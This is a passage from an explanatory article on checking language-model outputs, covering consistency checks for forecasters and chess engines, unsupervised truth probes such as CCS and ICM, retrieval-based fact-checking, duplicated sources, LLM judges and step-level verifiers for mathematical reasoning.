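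As with the suspect's alibi, a broken rule doesn't show which statement is wrong.

### What inconsistent forecasts cost

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will bet at those odds. To this forecaster, a ticket that pays $1 if a party wins is worth 60 cents. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket for each party and collects $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. Economists call this kind of riskless profit *arbitrage*.

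Forecasts of 90% and 10% offer no such profit, because the two tickets together cost $1, which is also the most they can pay out. These forecasts pass the check even if the party given a 10% chance is far ahead in every poll.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measure a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat the same bets without limit, so any inconsistency would allow infinite profit. They therefore assume a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

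If one of the two parties is certain to win, the trader's best move is to bring both prices from 60% down to 50%. This earns ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 on the winning party and ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the losing one, a profit of 0.041 whichever party wins. In general, if the forecasts for a statement and its negation are p and q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The measure is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and Paleka and colleagues count values of 0.01 or more as violations. It is 0.057 for forecasts of 89% and 1%, although both totals are ten points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near certainty because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

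### Testing systems that people cannot grade

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these tests for systems whose answers people can't grade, either because the system is better than any person at the task or because nobody knows the answer yet. Chess engines are an example of the first case, since no human player can reliably say whether an engine's evaluation of a difficult position is right. But even a beginner knows that turning the board around does not change who should win if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

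Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a test of 200,000 positions without pawns, its ratings changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions when the board was turned or mirrored into an equivalent one. In a test of 400,000 positions with only one legal move, its ratings before and after that move differed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of positions. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to 0% once Black had played it.

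When the engine searched eight times as much, the number of such failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But a program that looked for positions where the engine would fail found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate on questions chosen to cause trouble.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

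| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can't fall (or can't rise) over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check uses questions such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. The fourth requires P(A given B) · P(B) to equal P(B given A) · P(A), because both products equal the probability that A and B both happen. The researchers took GPT-4's small improvement on Bayes' rule as a sign that complicated checks may keep finding errors in better models. That is plausible, but this check was also stricter. Its score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 exceeded the threshold.

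Random variation between samples explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations. Telling GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite cut negation failures to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose to 17.3% and Bayes failures to 68.6%. Training a model to pass one of these checks may not improve its results on the others.

The rule need not involve probabilities. In 78 of 1,560 bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Hardly anyone would defend both decisions together, although lawyers may disagree about the right decision in each case.

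All these language models are old, and newer ones probably break simple rules less often. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a future model completely just because it passes these checks.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency is related to accuracy by comparing it with the *Brier score*, which can be calculated once the outcomes are known. For a yes/no event, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The average over many questions measures a forecaster's accuracy, and lower is better. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

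The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a program had written from news articles. All were about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, such as the opposite of a question or whether two events would both happen. To avoid odd combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a language model rated how relevant the questions were to each other. Another step rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation. Each forecaster answered every question separately, so it could not copy an earlier answer.

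The table gives the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

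These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters, several of which used the same model with different prompts. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on the MMLU exam questions correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, so the combined arbitrage measure predicted the Brier score only slightly better than the MMLU error rate did. A second measure, based on how much random error is expected in a forecast, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

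A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 · 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check was more informative.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. The second forecast implies a 50% chance for the event, and the trader's best price lies between the two, at about 60%. Their program returns this price as the new forecast. Applied to GPT-4o-mini, it made the forecasts more consistent on the relations it enforced, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other relations. The program can only find a compromise between the model's own answers, which may all rest on the same mistaken view of the event.

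### Correcting one answer with another

Mitchell and colleagues built ConCoRD to repair contradictions like the one about the sparrow. A question-answering model proposes answers with probabilities, an entailment model estimates which answers imply or contradict each other, and a MaxSAT solver looks for the best combination of answers.

Suppose the first model assigns a probability of 95% to "a sparrow is a bird" and 40% to "a sparrow has feet", and the entailment model assigns 90% to the first statement implying the second. Accepting a statement with probability p multiplies a combination's score by the statement's odds, p/(1 − p), which are 19 for the first statement and 0.67 for the second. Breaking the implication by accepting only the first statement also multiplies the score by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

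| Is a bird | Has feet | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 19 · 0.67 = 12.7 |
| yes | no | 19 · 0.1 = 1.9 |
| no | yes | 0.67 |
| no | no | 1 |

The system therefore changes the answer about feet to yes. With the same numbers for "a whale is a fish" and "a whale has gills", it would change the correct answer about gills from no to yes. The method helps when the model's confident answers are mostly right.

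ConCoRD's main test had 12,636 yes/no questions, such as whether a lion can drink. Accuracy was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model says yes to false statements or no to true ones. ConCoRD raised the F1 of a model called Macaw-Large from 0.831 to 0.914, and the share of applicable logical rules that its answers obeyed from 83.5% to 92.0%. When rules from a hand-collected list replaced the entailment model's guesses, the answers obeyed 93.4% of the rules but F1 was only 0.862, so the most consistent answers were not the most accurate. ConCoRD also needs some questions with known answers to set how much weight to give the question-answering model and the entailment model.

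Related questions can also show how stable a model's correct answers are. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading text to the prompt, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

Their measure, *neighbour-consistency belief*, combines the share of right answers to the main question, p₀, with the shares p₁, …, pₘ for m questions about related facts:

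p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

If a model always names the right mathematician as a former vice-president of a society, but answers four questions about his career correctly in 100%, 100%, 50% and 40% of samples, its score is the geometric mean of those four rates, 0.2^(1/4), or about 0.67. In one set of tests with pressure from other speakers, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. The score helps identify which known facts a model is more likely to get wrong under pressure, but calculating it requires the right answers to all the questions, so it can't be used to check an answer that isn't already known to be true.

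### Asking the question in reverse

Asking a model a question and its reverse can reveal that it made up an explanation after settling on an answer. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is the Rhine longer than the Loire?" and gives their lengths as 1,230 and 1,010 kilometres. In a new conversation, it also answers yes to "Is the Loire longer than the Rhine?", but gives the Loire's length as 1,300 kilometres. Either explanation would look fine alone, but the change in the Loire's length suggests that the model was inclined to answer yes and chose figures to fit.

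One such pair of answers could be due to chance, so establishing a pattern takes several samples of each question and many pairs of rivers. Even if the answers to a question and its reverse agree, the explanation may not have produced them. A model that associates the Rhine with great length would answer both questions correctly whatever figures it wrote in its explanation.

The test works well for the river questions because reversing the comparison leaves the facts unchanged. Other rewordings can change what is being asked. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models about differently framed versions of moral dilemmas and found contradiction rates of up to 78% within a single ethical theory. The versions were meant to raise slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may be reasonable.

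### Looking for truth inside a model

The negation rule can also be applied to a model's internal activity. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a popular misconception even if it has picked up the correct fact elsewhere. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to recover such facts with a method called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe without any labelled answers:

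1. Write each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe might just detect the last word.
4. Train the probe to turn the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true.

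If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Used alone, it would allow a useless probe that always outputs 0.5. The second term prevents this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
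|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so a probe that labels every truth false and every falsehood true has the same loss as a perfect one. In their tests, the researchers used whichever of the two readings matched the answer key better, though they also describe a way to choose without a key.

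Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for any general preference for one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 82.1% without the misleading prompt and 83.8% with it.

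### Features other than truth that pass the test

CCS relies on the assumption that few things represented inside a model behave like truth under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any property that divides questions into two groups can satisfy the formula perfectly. (Sebastian Farquhar was also the first author of the *Nature* study on semantic entropy.)

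Suppose a probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to every other question. It outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for "yes", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for "no". The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

This shows that such a probe would have a perfect loss, but training might not find it, so the researchers tested what training does find. They asked whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some perfectly.

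In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. The review's actual tone was still visible in the activations, but less prominent. When the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half the probes still predicted her opinion on the relevant topic.

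The consistency formula may not be the main reason CCS works. A standard technique that finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most makes similar predictions without using the rule that probabilities sum to one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS can fail because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is the last word, but the next most prominent difference need not be truth.

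Adding more rules would exclude some of these features. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests extending the formula from one statement and its negation to many related statements, so that a probe would also have to respect implications and conjunctions. A probe that tracks the number of letters in a question would surely fail this test, but one that tracks Alice's opinions might pass if they are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text believes.

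### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add another requirement. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false so that a model can predict each label from the others. It uses a pretrained model, one that has learned to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant. A set of labels D gets the score

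α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum, which the researchers call mutual predictability, is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognizes. Contradictions are simple ones, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so a program starts with about eight random labels and improves them. It picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a bad start. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

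The table compares the model's accuracy on new examples after this training with that of CCS and of the same model trained on external labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels by single annotators) |

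ICM also reached 79.7% accuracy at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people. In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. The assistant scored about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

These results depend mostly on mutual predictability, and less on logical consistency. Without logical consistency, the best runs were often just as good, but more runs ended with the same label on every claim, and on Alpaca this nearly always happened. Mutual predictability can also give a likely and an unlikely set of labels the same score. Suppose a model is certain that two claims are either both true or both false, and thinks "both true" is nine times as likely. Given one label, the other is certain,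 so "both true" and "both false" each get a perfect score. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares this score with the joint probability of all the labels, which would favour "both true". The two measures nearly agree when the later labels add little information to the earlier ones.

Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability overcomes the problem with CCS. The results in the table partly support this, since the labels matched the intended concept on all three tasks. But a common misconception could also produce labels that predict one another well. The researchers also could not rule out that the Llama models in the table had seen the test questions during training.

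Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as "better". ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing a model has learned about good poetry would lead it to that preference. ICM can only bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, and Wen and colleagues still want people to check that the model has understood the intended one.

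## Checking claims against outside evidence

Even an error that fits all of a model's other answers may conflict with outside documents, so many checking programs search for evidence.

### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary botanist:

> Clara Hume was a Scottish botanist. She was born in Perth in 1871 and studied in Edinburgh. In 1903 she joined an expedition to Iceland, where she discovered a new moss.

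A typical fact-checking program works in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims that can be true or false separately. The second sentence becomes "she was born in Perth in 1871" and "she studied in Edinburgh".
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Where she discovered a new moss" becomes "Clara Hume discovered a new moss in Iceland".
3. Search the web or a fixed collection of documents for passages about each claim.
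4. Give each claim and its passages to a judge, usually a language model or an entailment model, which decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

Here the search finds one encyclopedia entry.

| Claim | Encyclopedia entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Hume was a Scottish botanist. | agrees | supported |
| Clara Hume was born in Perth in 1871. | Perth, but in 1873 | contradicted |
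| Clara Hume studied in Edinburgh. | agrees | supported |
| Clara Hume joined an expedition to Iceland in 1903. | agrees | supported |
| Clara Hume discovered a new moss in Iceland. | no mention | not enough information |

The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, which is 3/5, or 60%. It depends on how finely the program splits the text. If the program had separated the place of birth from the year, the score would have been 4/6, or 67%. A contradicted claim lowers the score as much as a claim without evidence does. Writing less can also raise the score. If the model had written only the first sentence, it would have scored 100%.

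A single score also doesn't show where in the text the errors are. Chakrabarti's figures imply that in biographies written by Qwen3-32B, about 14% of claims at the start lack support, compared with about 45% at the end.

### FActScore, SAFE and newer systems

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure the share of claims in generated biographies that Wikipedia supports. Human raters found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. The automated version came within two percentage points of the human scores, but it could still disagree with the raters on individual claims, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in the total.

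In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE, which checks claims using Google Search instead of a fixed collection of documents and can search several times for one claim. It agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76, so the human labels were an imperfect standard.

They also proposed a score that does not favour short answers. It combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number K that a reader would want, capped at 1. The score is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). With K = 10, Hume's biography has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.3 and a score of 0.4. Its first sentence alone scores 0.18.

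Later systems try to avoid splitting sentences unnecessarily. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) maps how a sentence connects people, places and things. If these form one compact group, the program checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each connection separately and searches again for evidence on any that the first search did not settle. The researchers report that it had the best average result of the systems they compared, on three benchmarks and with five underlying models.

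The judge limits how accurate any such system can be. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 81.6% when it looked for factual errors without any documents, and 82.7% when it compared responses with a supplied source. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed responses that the judge catches and the share of clean ones that it passes. The two tasks used different responses, so these figures don't show how much a source helps.

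Perplexity Decider, a much cheaper model, had the same balanced accuracy on the second task but made different mistakes. The last column applies Bayes' rule using the test's own mix of responses, 65% of which were clean.

| Judge | Flawed responses accepted | Clean responses rejected | Accepted responses that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 96% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 85% |

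GPT-6 Sol is the better choice if an unsupported claim could do harm, and Perplexity Decider if someone has to review every rejected response by hand.

### Support by a source is not truth

If the parish register shows that Clara Hume was born in 1871, the encyclopedia is wrong and the program has marked a true claim as contradicted. If the model had written 1873, the encyclopedia's date, the program would have marked a false claim as supported. The claim about the moss may also be true, if the only report of the discovery is in a journal the search did not cover.

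Whether a claim should be checked for support in a source or for truth depends on the task. Someone who wants a summary of a contract needs to know whether the contract supports it, even if the contract contains a mistake. A reader of a biography wants to know whether it is true, and the source document is only evidence of that. A verdict of "supported" can be enough for the first reader, but for the second it is only as reliable as the source.

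### Bad splitting, missing evidence and misread evidence

Splitting can change a claim before the search begins. If a text states that a handbook wrongly credits Hume with discovering the moss, a careless split produces "Hume discovered the moss", and the program then checks something the text denies. Rewriting can also add information. *TriQua* (2026) tests whether extracted claims keep their original meaning and make sense alone, and finds that one method sometimes adds details that are not in the text.

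In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked the same 293 claims twice with one small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, to separate search errors from judgment errors. The model first searched small collections of passages that human annotators had selected as evidence, then searched all of Wikipedia or, for the real-world claims, large archives of web pages.

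| Claims | Accuracy with small collections | Accuracy with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (about Wikipedia topics) | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 (the same, but written to be difficult) | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 65.0% | 36.0% |

With the small collections, the search gave the judge all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, yet the final verdict was wrong on 56 of those 226. In one of these errors, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge wrote that the claim was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

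Such rules can do more harm than good. On the real-world claims, they reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The most harmful rule triggered an extra check whenever a claim reported what someone had said. It misclassified "35% of revenue goes to states" as such a claim because it parsed "states" as a verb.

With the full collections, missing evidence became a serious problem for the real-world claims. Of 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages, only 39 had all of those pages in the archive, and the judge received passages from every cited page for only six claims.

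The loss on the Wikipedia claims had a different cause. On the 128 claims that Wikipedia could settle, the system was right 101 times whether it searched a small collection or all of Wikipedia. On the 65 it could not settle, correct verdicts fell from 49 with the small collections to 14 with all of Wikipedia. The small collections often contained nothing about the subject of these claims, so the judge correctly answered "not enough information". All of Wikipedia contains related pages, which the judge usually treated as proof or disproof. Retrieving relevant but inconclusive text can therefore lead to more wrong verdicts than retrieving nothing.

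Letting the model plan its own searches did not clearly improve accuracy, although it took about 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of one. A stronger model might make better use of the extra searches. The researchers had used these claims while developing the system, so its accuracy on new claims could differ.

Evidence can also be out of date. A page from last year may support the claim that someone is mayor even though she has since lost an election. To catch this, the program has to compare the page's date with the time the claim refers to.

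### Sources that copy one another

A second source helps only if its information doesn't come from the first. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) therefore groups sources by where their evidence came from, such as an interview, a measurement or a dataset. Two newspapers that print the same press release count as one source.

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) analysed 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content.

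The researchers then showed four language models false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints and a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
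| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Reprints made the two small models much more likely to believe a claim. The increase for the Gemini models could be due to chance, though Flash already believed nearly every claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim after three reports in different words. When a note explained that the reports were rewrites of one story, it accepted fewer, but still 36%.

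A program can remove copied reports before they reach the judge. In a test with 15,084 real articles and inserted claims, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of copied false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9%. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. The researchers had to detect rewrites by comparing the names in the articles, because their program for finding similar text recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

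In medicine, two papers can have different titles, authors and results and still describe the same patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a report on a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, a later analysis of the same trial and a report on a separate trial. When asked directly, the model identified the separate trial in all ten attempts. But when it weighed the evidence for the drug, it counted the later analysis as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same happened with two other treatments. In two further cases, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. These are very few cases, but they show that a model can identify two sources as related and still count them as independent evidence.

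### Evidence written by language models

Outside evidence is less independent if a language model wrote it. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search services. Of the cited pages the researchers could read, a detection program classified about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because the program missed about 31% of test articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

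An AI-written page can still be correct. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment in which 67% of the available pages were AI-written. More than 80% of the search results were AI-written, but the accuracy of the answers remained stable.

The greater danger is that a model may end up confirming its own answers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, added these to the sources and repeated the process. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time. The study shows that sampled answers can come to agree without any new evidence, but it does not measure how often false claims spread this way, because the questions had no single right answer (one asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch).

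### A judge that relies on its own memory

A judge may also ignore the evidence and answer from what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by asking models to grade answers against a reference answer. The researchers sometimes replaced the reference with a wrong answer, but the judge was supposed to follow it either way. The table shows how often judges followed the wrong reference on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

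| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so GPT-4o did no better than guessing. The problem was much smaller in models that reason before answering. It also nearly disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given on its own, which suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but relied more on their memory than on the reference.

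Whether this is a fault again depends on the task. If the task is to report what an encyclopedia entry supports, a judge that ignores a wrong entry has failed, even though it may be right about Hume's birth. A model can't use its memory to catch a source's error if it remembers the same error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models adopt a source's error more often if they already consider that wrong answer plausible.

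### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims one at a time misses what the text implies by combining them. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A second version puts the outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event happened, but the new order shifts the blame to Amy.

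The researchers made such versions of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and tested whether automatic checkers gave the original summaries higher scores. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. The best checker, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text at once, reached 0.64. Newer models may well do better, but a program that discards the order of the claims can't detect the change. The researchers' method, which also checks the order of events, improved on the other claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points.

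### Combining evidence with the model's own certainty

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow, and irrelevant results can mislead the judge. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, therefore use two internal signals to decide when and how to search.

The first measure is certainty, which is usually the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false". If it gives 90% to one and 10% to the other, the certainty is 0.8. The second measure is consistency. To calculate it, the model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. An entailment model estimates the probability that the explanations in each opposing pair contradict each other, and the consistency is one minus the average of these probabilities.

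The idea is that a model that has learned the correct answer will give it whichever assumption it is told to make, so explanations from opposite assumptions should agree. For example, if told to assume that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model would still write that the capital is Canberra.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | answers without searching |
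| high | low | searches for the points on which the explanations conflict |
| low | high | asks the model what information is missing and searches for that |
| low | low | searches repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

The researchers compared this system with SAFE and with FIRE, which searches until the model reports enough confidence to answer. The table shows F1 scores with GPT-4o, first for true claims and then for false ones.

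| Claims | SAFE | FIRE | Certainty and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific findings) | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| FELMWK (general knowledge) | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.68 |
| HoVER (claims that combine several facts) | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.76 |

The paper reports improvements of up to 15.2% on false claims. The 15.2% figure is the relative gain over FIRE on HoVER, from 0.66 to 0.76. SAFE had already scored 0.68 there, and most of the other gains over the better of the two older systems are two to four points. The new system sometimes did worse with other models. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Flash it scored 0.70 on HoVER's false claims, while FIRE scored 0.73.

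Part of the benefit seems to come from the certainty and consistency signals themselves, because they guided search better than the model's self-reported confidence when both systems had the same search tool. It is less clear which kind of search suits which claims. In the paper's table, searching for specific points beat a broad search in five of six comparisons, but the accompanying text describes two of those five as wins for the broad search.

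The system saves time by skipping the search when both signals are high, but this leaves some errors unchecked. If a model has learned a misconception so well that it repeats it under both assumptions, the system will accept it without searching for evidence. A model that argues skilfully for either side will appear inconsistent even when it has learned the correct answer, but this only causes an unnecessary search.

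## Models that grade reasoning

An encyclopedia can confirm a botanist's birth date, but documents rarely show whether a new solution to a mathematics problem is correct, so someone has to read the reasoning. Language models increasingly do this. Some are general chatbots prompted to grade solutions, and others are verifiers trained to score either a whole solution or each of its steps.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

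An *answer-level verifier* estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained an early one on school math problems with known answers (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). A GPT-3 model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a program labelled a solution correct if its final number matched the known answer. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

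Drawing more solutions improved results up to about 400 solutions, after which results began to get worse. The researchers attributed this to very large pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large solver, and suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than a thorough check.

Labels based on final answers are cheap, but they treat a lucky solution as a good one. Suppose a 60-litre tank is one third full, and the question is how much water it takes to fill it. The tank contains 20 litres, so the answer is 40. A model writes:

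| Step | Is it right? | Continuations that end in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One third of 60 litres is 20 litres. | yes | 9 of 10 |
| 2. So the tank contains 60 − 20 = 40 litres. | no, it contains 20 | 2 of 10 |
| 3. So it takes 40 litres to fill the tank. | true, but it doesn't follow from step 2 | 10 of 10 |

Step 2 treats the tank as one third empty, and step 3 confuses the water in the tank with the space left. The two mistakes cancel out, so the solution gets the label "correct". But anyone who used the solution to find out how much water was in the tank would get twice the true amount.

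A *step-level verifier*, usually called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution separately. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels. It clearly outperformed a verifier trained on final answers, and their best system solved 78% of a representative set of problems from the MATH competition benchmark.

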